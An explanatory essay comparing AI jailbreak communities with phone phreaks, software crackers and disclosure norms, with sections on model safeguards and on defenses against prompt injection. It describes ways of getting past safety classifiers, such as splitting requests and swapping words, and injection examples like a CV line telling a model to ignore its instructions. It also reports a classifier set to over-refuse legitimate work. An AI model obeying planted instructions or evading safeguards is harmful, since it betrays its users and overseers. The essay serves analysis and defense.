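# Crowdsourced AI jailbreaks compared with earlier hacker communities and disclosure norms

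## What jailbreaks, exploits and disclosure rules are

An AI jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. A chatbot that normally declines to write a computer virus may write one if the user words the request unusually or spreads it over several messages. Many of the people who find jailbreaks work outside AI companies, and many of them post what they find.

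Earlier communities did much the same. Phone phreaks traded ways of getting into the telephone network, crackers stripped the copy protection from software and shared the results, and security researchers argued for years about whether to publish the flaws they found in other people's programs. Companies sued some of these people and prosecutors charged others, while some vendors later began to pay for the same kind of work. AI companies have taken much of their vocabulary for jailbreaks, and many of their customs, from that history. The customs may not suit language models, because these are harder to repair than operating systems.

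### A software flaw and its patch

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do something its owner meant to prevent. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A bug in FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, illustrates all three terms and can be understood without technical knowledge.

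On January 19, 2019, Grant Thompson, a 14-year-old in Tucson, Arizona, was calling friends to play a video game when he accidentally found a way to listen through a phone whose owner had not picked up, as Liedtke reported in *Apple releases update to prevent FaceTime eavesdropping* (2019). The vulnerability was a mistake in the logic that handled group calls. The exploit required no programming. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Patches FaceTime Spying Vulnerability*, the caller rang the target and then added the caller's own number to the group chat. The call still looked unanswered to the target, but the caller could already hear, and possibly see, whoever was there.

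Thompson's mother, Michele, tried for more than a week to get Apple's attention. On January 21 she wrote on Twitter that her son had found a major flaw and that she had video and had filed a bug report, but she didn't explain how the flaw worked (post reprinted in Newcomb, 2019, *Apple iOS Update Fixes Group FaceTime Privacy Bug*). Apple switched off group calls for everyone only after the details became public. It then fixed the flaw on its servers and released a patch, iOS 12.1.4, on February 7.

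Apple's *About the security content of iOS 12.1.4* (2019) credits two people with finding the bug, Thompson and Daven Morris of Arlington, Texas. If Morris found it on his own, this was a case of rediscovery, in which different people find the same flaw independently. Rediscovery matters to arguments about secrecy because a vendor that silences one finder does not stop others from finding the same flaw.

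### How companies keep a model from giving dangerous help

A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, a small piece of text. Its training text includes plenty of chemistry and malicious code, so a company that offers the model to the public has to add restraints. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both describe several layers of restraints.

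Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline requests for, say, malware or help with fraud. It produces a strong tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, and the strength varies from model to model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on the company's own jailbreak tests for hacking assistance, its new model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is a reason not to rely on training alone.

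The next layer is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trained its first "constitutional" classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow (college chemistry homework) and what to block (the synthesis of certain restricted chemicals). *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

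Attackers still got past the classifiers. Some broke a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model replace dangerous words in its answer with harmless ones, which worked because the classifiers evaluated the question and the answer separately. Anthropic's replacement evaluates them together. Running it on every conversation would have taken too much computing, so a much lighter check on the model's internal activity runs first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1%. In 1,700 hours of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do), testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability.

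Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. This leads to needless refusals for users with legitimate work.

Account monitoring covers more than a single conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes each interaction and then examines the summaries together, which can reveal patterns that no single message would show. The company can then warn the user or close the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. Those totals cover every kind of breach of its terms, including use from unsupported regions, so they do not measure jailbreaking. OpenAI also adjusts the model to the account, and Astra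 refuses a wider range of requests from users the company rates as higher risk.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much of this protection they defeat. The mildest unblock only requests in the safety margin, so what the user gets was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past both the model's training and the classifiers, but only for one behavior, so an attacker who wants something else has to start again. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests.

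Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes more than one answer. Anthropic noted in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that when an attack depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. Neither kind of jailbreak automatically defeats account monitoring. Someone who uses a universal jailbreak on a company's own service still leaves a record of the conversations, and the company may notice and close the account, though perhaps not before the user has the answers.

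Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It says that ordinary software is never free of vulnerabilities either, but that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains some of the difference. Apple could trace the FaceTime bug to a mistake in how the service handled calls. A model, by contrast, is a statistical system that everyone expects to make some mistakes, and there is no clear boundary between its exploited and unexploited states. One bad answer may therefore mean very little. In the paper's example of a spam filter, a report that one junk message got through is of limited use, while a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose.

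### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to defeat the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text where the model will read it, and the text hijacks a model that someone else is using.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text as a single stream. This can happen even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and the recruiter has done nothing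 wrong.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, traces it to the way developers build such products, by "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input". There is no such mixture to exploit when a user types a forbidden request straight into a chatbot. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and specialists still do. In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan use the term for both, including the old trick of asking a chatbot to put forbidden instructions into a story. Their main point is that a vendor can block a particular technique once someone discovers it but cannot block every undiscovered one, and this applies to both attacks.

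The distinction affects who benefits from a warning. The recruiter would want to know about hidden text in CVs, and could stop using the tool until the developer made it safer. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a crime doesn't want protection from the jailbreak. The eventual victim may never have used the chatbot, and has no setting to change that would protect them.

### Whom to tell about a flaw

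Someone who finds a flaw can keep it secret, publish it at once or tell the vendor first. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes these options and some variations. CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws for longer than any other organization. It acknowledges that people in the field disagree strongly about which option is proper.

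The argument for keeping vulnerabilities secret is that attackers cannot exploit flaws they don't know about. Vendors sometimes prefer secrecy, and some enforce it by contract. Apple keeps security problems secret temporarily, and does not discuss or confirm them until it has investigated and has a fix ready, which it says protects its customers. Permanent secrecy can fail because outsiders keep looking for flaws. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says vendors "have no monopoly on the ability to discover vulnerabilities". Secrecy can also leave users unprotected after a fix is released, since people are less likely to install an update if they don't know it fixes a security flaw.

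Full disclosure means publishing all details of a vulnerability to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. The vendor typically gets less than a day's warning, or none. Defenders of full disclosure say that users have a right to know the risks they run and that publicity makes vendors act. Subscribers to the Bugtraq mailing list pressed the second argument hard in the 1990s. The FaceTime case gives it some support, because the Thompsons achieved little by reporting the bug, but Apple quickly turned the feature off once the details were public. Some open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, also handle their own flaws in public so that more people can check the problem and test the fix. Critics object that attackers read the same announcement and, until there is a patch, may be the only ones who can use it.

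Coordinated disclosure, which grew out of the dispute over full disclosure, means telling the vendor about a vulnerability first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The finder and the vendor negotiate the publication date, sometimes through an intermediary such as CERT/CC. They usually withhold some technical detail when they publish, to slow down anyone building an exploit while users install the patch. If the talks fail, the finder may publish everything anyway. CERT/CC regards coordinated disclosure as the best balance between the public's right to know and the danger of telling attackers too early.

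Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, the period in which those told of a flaw agree to keep it secret. A longer embargo is not always safer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners warn in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that attackers may find the flaw independently during the embargo, and that each additional person told makes a leak more likely.

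Three instruments come up repeatedly in these dealings:

- A bug bounty is a standing offer by a vendor to pay outsiders who report flaws under set rules; Apple's, which began in 2016, was offering up to $200,000 for a single bug when it paid the Thompsons an undisclosed sum.
- A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids the signer to reveal what was found, and CISA and its partners advise vendors against imposing one as a blanket condition.
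- A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test a system in good faith.

The ban matters more in AI than it did for most software because a researcher who probes a chatbot for jailbreaks sends the kind of messages that account monitoring is designed to catch. If the provider closes the researcher's account, the research ends.

### Five questions for each case

The cases range from the twentieth-century telephone network to the AI models of 2026, and the same five questions apply to each.

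1. How did people find the flaws? A teenager stumbled on the FaceTime bug, but other finders worked for months, or for pay.
2. How did the flaws spread? A method that one person needs great skill to discover may need none to copy.
3. What did the vendor do? It might ignore the finder, as Apple did at first, or offer thanks, money or a lawsuit.
4. What did the law do? Over FaceTime the legal trouble fell on Apple: SecurityWeek reported a New York investigation into its slow response, and a suit by a Texas lawyer who alleged that someone had used the bug to record a client's private deposition. In other cases it fell on the people who found or published the flaw.
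5. What became of the flaw? A patch may close it for good, or the vendor may block one version of the method and meet another the following week.

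## Phone phreaks and the blue box

A blue box was a small electronic device that played tones into a telephone. The tones let a caller take control of long-distance lines in the Bell System, the AT&T companies that ran most American telephones, and call much of the world for free. The hobbyists who explored the network this way called themselves phone phreaks. AT&T tracked them down and helped convict many of them, but the vulnerability lasted into the 1980s because it was part of the network's design.

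### Control signals on the voice line

Bell needed its switching offices to signal to one another automatically so that customers could dial long-distance calls without an operator. It sent these signals over the same circuit as the conversation, which is called in-band signaling. Weaver and Newell (1954) explained why in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, published in Bell's technical journal. Bell already had other methods, including a separate telegraph channel and a tone pitched just above the voice range. But a tone within the voice range would work on any line that could carry speech, however long, and needed no extra equipment along the way. Callers seldom had to talk during signaling, so signals and speech rarely interfered with each other.

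The main signal was a steady 2600 Hz tone. A trunk (a line between two switching offices) carried the tone while it was idle. When the tone stopped, the office at the far end treated the trunk as in use and got ready to receive a number. When the tone returned, that office disconnected the call. The digits usually traveled as pairs of tones drawn from six frequencies. For example, 900 and 1300 Hz together meant 5.

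Weaver and Newell knew that other sounds could imitate the signal. In one series of observations on lines out of New York, they counted 69 false signals. Speech caused 48 of them, and at this frequency the sound responsible was usually a long "e", as in "feet". Two came from adults whistling. Bell's receivers therefore ignored the tone if the line was also carrying much sound at other frequencies. This protected conversations from accidental signals but did nothing to stop someone from deliberately playing a clean tone.

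### How a blue box made a free call

The journalist Ron Rosenbaum (1971), in *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, an article for *Esquire* magazine, got his explanation from a manufacturer of the boxes whom he called Al Gilbertson. In Gilbertson's example, a caller in New Orleans wants to reach New York:

1. The caller dials a toll-free 800 number in Los Angeles. The New Orleans office takes an idle trunk to Los Angeles, stops the tone on it, and notes on its accounting tape that the caller has begun an 800 call.
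2. While the Los Angeles number is ringing, the caller holds the box to the mouthpiece and plays 2600 Hz. The Los Angeles equipment reacts as if New Orleans had hung up, and stops the ringing. The caller, however, is still connected to the trunk.
3. The caller stops the tone. The Los Angeles equipment reacts as if a new call were starting and waits for a number.
4. The caller plays a pair of tones that announces a number, then the pairs for the New York number, then a pair that means "start". Los Angeles routes the call to New York.
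5. When someone in New York answers, the accounting tape in New Orleans shows an answer to the 800 call, and later the end of it. The billing computer skips 800 calls, so the caller pays nothing.

The tape still showed a suspiciously long call, since few people spend two hours on the phone to a company's toll-free line. Gilbertson blamed a recent wave of arrests on buyers who had started their calls through directory assistance instead of an 800 number. Those calls produced a billing entry, and the accounting computer flagged a two-hour call to directory assistance in Akron, Ohio, as an error for security staff to investigate.

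### What Bell had published

Bell had published the scheme itself. Weaver and Newell's article named the frequency and explained what its presence and absence meant. *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (1960), in the same journal, listed the frequencies for the digits. Bell was proud of the system, and in 1950 it had run an advertisement that showed telephone digits as musical notes.

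Gilbertson said he found the frequencies in a journal in his engineering school's library and had a working box about twelve hours later. By 1971, he said, Bell had withdrawn that issue from engineering libraries. Phreaks were already passing the frequencies around, and one had arranged for them to be recorded in a talking book for the blind.

Some phreaks could make free calls without a blue box. Joe Engressia, who was blind and had perfect pitch, whistled free long-distance calls for fellow students at the University of South Florida in the late 1960s. The switching equipment also accepted digits as short pulses of the 2600 Hz tone, so a good enough whistler could dial with that one note. According to Gilbertson, the circuits responded to Engressia's whistle as they did to the company's tone, although a human operator could tell the two apart.

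A toy whistle from boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal happened to produce the same note, and John Draper, an engineer, took the name Captain Crunch from it. Rosenbaum credits an unnamed phreak with noticing the whistle, though popular accounts often credit Draper. Rosenbaum also quotes Captain Crunch as saying that he learned about the network's flaws from "a couple of blind kids" who wanted him to build a device.

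### From lone discoverers to a national network

The phreaks' first meeting places were loop-arounds, pairs of test numbers inside telephone exchanges. If two people each dialed one number of a pair, they could talk for free. A phreak who used the name Mark Bernay worked out the trick from clues in a trade journal, then found that dozens of people were already using it, having learned it from an 18-year-old at a reform school in Long Beach. Years later, software vendors had to worry about the same kind of independent rediscovery.

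Bernay then traveled the West Coast advertising loop-arounds with stickers he pasted in phone books. The stickers gave numbers to call for "an interesting tape recording", which explained loop-arounds and listed more of them. Hardly anyone tried it for a while, but then two girls in Oregon told their friends. A teenager in Seattle told a blind friend, who taught other blind teenagers at a winter camp in Los Angeles. A year later, one of them took the method to a summer camp in Vermont.

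The telephone company accidentally helped unite these groups. When it exposed Engressia's whistling, newspapers and magazines picked up the story, and phreaks from Los Angeles, Seattle and Massachusetts called him. He gave them one another's numbers. Within a year, by Rosenbaum's account, the scattered groups had become a nationwide underground. For months they traded methods day and night on "2111", a conference line that ran through an unused test circuit in Vancouver. The circuit disappeared on April 1, 1971, when the exchange changed its equipment.

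By then a beginner could make free calls without understanding how they worked. Phreaks sent one another cassettes of the tones, with a voice naming the digit before each tone. Others sold finished boxes. Gilbertson said he had charged $1,500 apiece before a Las Vegas gambling syndicate ordered a thousand at $300 each. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs also built and sold blue boxes before they founded Apple.

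Phreaks did not agree that all information should be shared with everyone. Captain Crunch told Rosenbaum that three people could jam the whole country's long-distance network, refused to explain how, and asked him to keep such information away from the "radical underground". Rosenbaum's article nevertheless described phreaking in enough detail to bring in many newcomers. A phreak newsletter, TAP, circulated more details. In June 1972 the magazine *Ramparts* printed a wiring diagram for a "mute box", a device for receiving long-distance calls without charge to the caller. Police and telephone company officials seized copies from newsstands or forced their recall, at a heavy cost to the magazine. But in June 1975 the amateur radio magazine *73* explained how to build a blue box, and do-it-yourself kits went on sale at about the same time.

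### What AT&T did

AT&T first responded with surveillance. In the early 1960s, under a program known as Greenstar, Bell Laboratories developed equipment that automatically scanned long-distance trunks for signs of fraud. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article from about 1978 in a magazine for Bell managers, Gum and Oxford described the equipment as "toll trunk test units" and stressed that the scanning was mechanical, to protect callers' privacy. The scanning revealed widespread illegal calling and led to the prosecution of several major offenders, many of them linked to organized crime.

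Investigators later used billing records and equipment on a suspect's line. In a 1975 case, Pacific Telephone used a counter that registered each burst of 2600 Hz, a tape recorder that ran for two minutes after every burst, and a printer that listed ordinary calls in black ink and blue-box calls in red. Like AI companies' account monitoring today, these methods identified users without removing the vulnerability.

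Gum and Oxford put the Bell System's losses to toll fraud at about $27 million in a year. The total included calls made with invalid telephone credit cards or charged to strangers, and most of it had nothing to do with phreaks. Provable losses to electronic devices were about $1 million, or 4%, though Gum and Oxford warned that the true figure might be many times higher. In 1976 police arrested 160 people for using such devices, and courts convicted 144 of them. Investigators impounded 168 blue boxes.

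Prosecutors relied on fraud statutes, since most computer crime laws came later. Federal wire fraud carried up to five years in prison, and 35 states made it a crime merely to possess a device for toll fraud. Bell also supported a federal ban on making, selling, owning or advertising such devices. Many of the people caught were not explorers, including the financier Bernard Cornfeld, who was convicted. Draper pleaded guilty to toll fraud and was sentenced to three to six months in Pennsylvania.

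The same magazine published an interview with an unnamed leading phreak who had served several months in prison. He said he had offered many times to work for AT&T as a consultant and "had refusals under all conditions". He also claimed that the company already had equipment that could stop 95% to 98% of blue boxes, for much less than it was spending on security staff. These are his own claims, and he had an obvious interest in looking useful. But at least one other company reacted similarly. Bernay, who had moved on to computers, found a way to read every password on a large shared machine at work. He left notes for its managers and wrote a program that would block his method, but they fired him. Bernay told Rosenbaum that their security staff had suggested hiring him to look for more flaws, but that more senior people had turned the idea down.

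### The separate channel

Bell eventually removed the vulnerability by taking the control signals off the voice line. In May 1976 it connected switching offices in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago with a new system in which computers exchanged control messages over a separate data link (Ritchie and Menard, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, 1978). Callers had no access to that link, so the equipment at the other end would treat a 2600 Hz tone played into the mouthpiece as ordinary sound.

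The change to separate signaling took years. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* describes an "evolutionary transition" that began with the long-distance network and would reach local offices later. Signaling System 7 (SS7), an international standard for separate signaling, spread in the 1980s, and by the end of that decade blue boxes worked on hardly any American routes. They worked for longer on some international lines, and European software pirates were still using computer programs to play the tones in the early 1990s.

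A companion article, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling: History and Description of a New Signaling System* (1978), cites the need for faster signaling and much greater capacity as reasons for the investment; fraud was not the main reason. Under the old method, a call could occupy a trunk for 10 to 15 seconds before anyone answered, and that time was wasted if nobody did.

The cost of the fix is hard to estimate because Bell was replacing much of the network anyway. Gilbertson guessed in 1971 that it would take "a few billion dollars and twenty years", and he was about right on the time. AT&T eventually wrote off several billion dollars when it switched to digital long-distance lines, but it made the switch under competition from Sprint, and the sum covered far more than signaling. Fraud alone could hardly have justified such spending. At $27 million a year, toll fraud of every kind would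 have taken about 74 years to reach $2 billion.

### Schneier's argument about language models

Bruce Schneier applied this history to AI in May 2024, in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security). He wrote that AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop this kind of attack while "data and control used the same channel". He sees the same mistake behind many computer security problems. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types part of a database command into a form's name field, and the database executes it.

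Language models have an extreme form of this problem because they receive both instructions and data as text. Schneier's example is an email assistant that opens a message with instructions to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete them. Schneier thinks that models cannot yet have separate channels for instructions and data, as telephones do, because people want the data to affect what the model does. He expects piecemeal defenses until researchers find a way to separate the two.

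CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, made the same comparison in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025). It notes that programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which send the database the structure of the command first and the user's input separately, so the database never reads the input as a command. CERT.at has found no equivalent for language models. To show why one is hard to design, it tells the story of a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the note "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary followed the email's instructions. Both readings of the note were reasonable, and keeping the note and the email in separate channels would not have settled which was right.

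### What a separate channel would mean for a model

AI developers try to separate instructions from other text by marking each stretch with a role, such as the user's request or the contents of a web page, and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the marks travel in the same stream as the text, and the model can ignore them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a language model can assign a role to text based on its style, even when the label says otherwise. They trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model was assigning to each piece of text. They then labeled an entire conversation as coming from the user, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave an 85% probability that the model was treating those passages as its own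 reasoning, and only a 2% probability that it was treating them as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Bell's switches had accepted Engressia's whistle for a similar reason, because they identified signals by their sound.

Researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first turns tokens into. It rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees, so the same word has one internal form as an instruction and another as data. The rotation adds no parameters, and developers can apply it to an existing model with some further training. In tests on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, attacks hidden in text succeeded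 4.9% of the time on one benchmark, down from 14.7% with ordinary role markers. On a harder benchmark, the rate fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. This is a real improvement, but a less complete fix than the separate telephone signaling channel, which stopped whistled tones from controlling calls.

An earlier method, StruQ, trains a model to follow only what arrives in an instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this requires retraining the model, which is difficult for a developer who only rents access to one. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who tailored their text to StruQ succeeded almost every time on one benchmark. They also report that attacks on a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, worked 4.7% of the time when the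 attacker had one attempt and 63% of the time when the attacker had a hundred.

In January 2026, Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote on Schneier on Security that nobody knew whether a model with one channel for commands and untrusted text could be made immune. Five months later, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture, which the paper calls for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) more tentatively lists the separation of instructions from data as a research problem "if attainable".

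The closest thing to Bell's solution so far leaves the model unchanged and restricts its actions. An ordinary program, which can't be manipulated by prompts, checks each step the model proposes against fixed rules. CERT.at suggests that an assistant reading email might be allowed to propose a calendar entry but not to delete an appointment. One such system, CaMeL, completed 77% of test tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It also needed almost three times as much text processing. Narisetty and colleagues tested another system, Progent, on a small open model. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it did no better. They call this a single small data point and warn that earlier defenses also looked strong until attackers studied them.

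### Why the parallel fits injection better than jailbreaks

All these systems rely on someone being able to specify in advance which text has authority. This is usually possible with prompt injection. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has a right to supply information to the recruiter's model but not to direct it, just as a telephone customer had a right to talk on the line but not to operate the switches. Separating content from commands would stop both the hidden instruction and the blue box.

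A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is already using the instruction channel, and is entitled to. In Schneier and Raghavan's example, a user asks for forbidden instructions in the form of a story. Even if the model could identify perfectly which words came from the user, that would not settle whether it should write the story. Narisetty and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating an agent's harmful actions as an authorization problem and a chatbot's harmful statements as a content problem. Zverev and colleagues likewise designed their method for products such as email software, where the source of each text is known, and left out general-purpose chatbots.

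Some jailbreaks imitate the company's own instructions or the model's earlier replies, and separating those more clearly from the user's text would help against them. Ye and colleagues therefore count these jailbreaks as prompt injections, but they note that jailbreaking in a chat is a broader category.

Socially, the blue box resembles a jailbreak more than an injection, because customers used it to defeat limits set by the company. But it exploited a different technical weakness, and a better match for the jailbreak appears elsewhere in Rosenbaum's article. Randy, a blind 16-year-old with the voice of a much older man, called a switchman in Detroit, where the company had closed a pair of loop-around numbers. He said he was calling from a test board in Tulsa, talked knowledgeably about the equipment, and persuaded the switchman to reopen the loop. Moving the control signals to another line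 would not have stopped him, because he played no tones and used the voice channel as intended, to talk to someone who had the power to do what he wanted.

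## Copy-protection crackers, DVD decryption and the jailbroken iPhone

Phone phreaks attacked a network that AT&T owned and could monitor. A teenager who bought a copy-protected game in 1983, by contrast, had the whole product at home and could spend weeks trying to break the protection without the publisher knowing. If the teenager succeeded, the publisher could use a stronger scheme on its next game but couldn't change the disks it had already sold. Film studios later had the same problem with DVDs, as did Apple with the iPhone, though software updates partly solved it for Apple.

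### How a crack removed copy protection

Software companies adopted copy protection because they feared that nobody would pay for programs that anyone could copy. The protection also stopped buyers from making backups of software they legally owned, as Vice's *Don’t Copy That Floppy* points out.

Many early schemes altered the disk's layout. A floppy disk stores data in concentric rings called tracks, each numbered so that the drive can find it. *Microsoft Adventure*, a 1979 game for the TRS-80 computer, numbered most of its tracks downward from 127 in steps of two, instead of from 1 to 34. A small start-up program on the disk adjusted the computer's disk routines to match. Ordinary copying programs lacked that adjustment, so they could not read the disk.

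A pirate could either duplicate a copy-protected disk, protection included, or crack it so that the game ran without the protection, as Maher explains in *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* (2016). Nick Andrew, an Australian teenager, did both with *Microsoft Adventure*. He wrote a copying program that used the disk's unusual track numbers, and had a working duplicate after about two days. Then he realized that he could copy those tracks to a new disk with normal numbers and leave out the special start-up program. Anyone could copy the new disk with ordinary tools.

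Later schemes were more elaborate but shared the weakness that the disk had to contain everything the computer needed to read it. *Ultima III* (1983) varied the markers around each block of data according to a table inside the game's disk-reading routine. A cracker could pause the game as it started, save that routine from memory, and have a normal copying program use it to read the protected disk and write an unprotected copy.

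Few schemes lasted more than a day or two, according to Maher. The great exception was *Dungeon Master*, which FTL published for the Atari ST in December 1987. FTL had modified its duplicating machine to write a "fuzzy" bit that a drive would read sometimes as 1 and sometimes as 0. The Atari's own drive could not write such a bit, so the bit on a copied disk always gave the same reading. The game tested for this from about half a dozen places in its code, including one hidden in the graphics file. A failed test made the game unstable only after some minutes. Crackers released version after version that turned out to be broken, and took more than a year to find every test.

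Doug Bell, one of the game's developers, said that FTL sold more than one copy for every two Atari STs, and took this as proof that good protection pays. Maher considers the case a historical aberration. Even Bell had expected crackers to break the protection eventually, and wanted only to delay them while the game was selling.

### The race to be first

Most crackers were teenage boys and young men. They worked in groups, each wanting to be the first to crack and circulate a new game. Albert (2020), in *New Scenes, New Markets*, traces their "scene" from the United States in the early 1980s to western and northern Europe, where it fully developed later in the decade.

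The groups divided the work among members who removed the copy protection, made graphics and music, or handled distribution. *‘Illegal Guys’* (Wasiak, 2012) quotes a German cracker called Weasel on how he joined one. At a meeting in a Burger King, the members gave him the game *Ikari Warriors* to crack by the following week and told him they doubted he could do it. The group's only cracker then inspected his work at length before letting him in.

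Each group signed its releases with a crack intro, a screen that appeared before the game. In *Crack Intros*, Reunanen, Wasiak and Botz (2015) examined 50 early examples from the Apple II and found credits on all of them. Twenty-eight also gave phone numbers for bulletin boards, computers that people dialed to exchange files and messages. In 100 later intros for the Commodore 64, 89 of the scrolling texts carried credits, 64 greeted other groups, and eight arranged the greetings as a ranking.

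Groups earned status by releasing working cracks quickly. In 1988 the scene magazine *Illegal* complained that some American groups were rushing games out without even looking at them. A respected cracker might also fix the publisher's bugs, compress the game to fit on one disk, or add an option for unlimited lives. Crackers despised anyone who put a new intro on another group's work. They also looked down on selling cracks, though Albert found that several groups sold subscriptions through classified advertisements, usually under other names, to cover their expenses.

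The scene did not reward teaching, and groups that gave away cracked games hid their techniques from rivals and the public. They could do this because players could use a crack without learning how it was made. The method behind an AI jailbreak is harder to keep secret because it is the prompt itself, and anyone who can paste the prompt into a chatbot can also read, alter and share it.

American groups distributed their releases through password-protected bulletin boards. In Europe, modems were scarce and international calls expensive, so groups mailed floppy disks to one another and met at "copy parties". The largest, in the Dutch town of Venlo, drew more than a thousand people at its peak.

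Copyright in software became mandatory across the European Community only in 1993, but around 1990 police in West Germany, Denmark, Sweden and France increasingly raided crackers' homes, confiscated their computers and imposed fines. Crack intros stopped giving addresses and phone numbers. By then many of the original crackers were looking for jobs, and games companies welcomed them. Wasiak writes that former crackers ran some of the most innovative European studios, including Core Design, which made *Tomb Raider*.

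### Section 1201

Copyright law already prohibited unauthorized copying when the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. Section 1201 of the act also banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The section's text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*.

Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. It also prohibits making or distributing tools designed mainly to defeat such measures or limits on copying. It does not prohibit the act of defeating a copying limit, although what a person does afterward may infringe copyright, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* notes. A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 for each act or device without proving any loss. Someone who breaks the law willfully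 and for profit faces up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense.

Congress included conditional exceptions for research. A researcher studying encryption must first try in good faith to get permission. In deciding whether the exception applies, a court considers how the researcher published the findings and whether the researcher told the copyright owner about them. The law therefore favors something like coordinated disclosure. A separate exception for security testing applies only if the owner or operator of the computer has authorized the test.

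Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also temporarily exempt users of particular kinds of work from the ban on circumvention. These exemptions do not lift the ban on distributing tools.

### DeCSS and the ruling on code

In 1997, film studios began selling DVDs encrypted with a system called CSS. Licensed players used secret keys to decrypt a film for viewing but gave the viewer no way to copy it. The manufacturers had promised to keep the keys confidential, but every player they sold had a set inside it.

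In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed DVD player for Windows. He apparently wanted to build a player for Linux, an operating system that had no licensed one. Their program, DeCSS, decrypted a DVD and saved the film to the user's hard drive with almost no loss of quality. By the end of the year, hundreds of websites were posting it. The studios sent letters to many of them demanding that they remove it, and some refused.

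Eric Corley was among those who posted DeCSS. He published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine named after the phreaks' tone. Eight studios sued him in January 2000, and a judge ordered him to take the program down. He complied, but he urged more sites to post it and kept linking to other copies, which he called "electronic civil disobedience".

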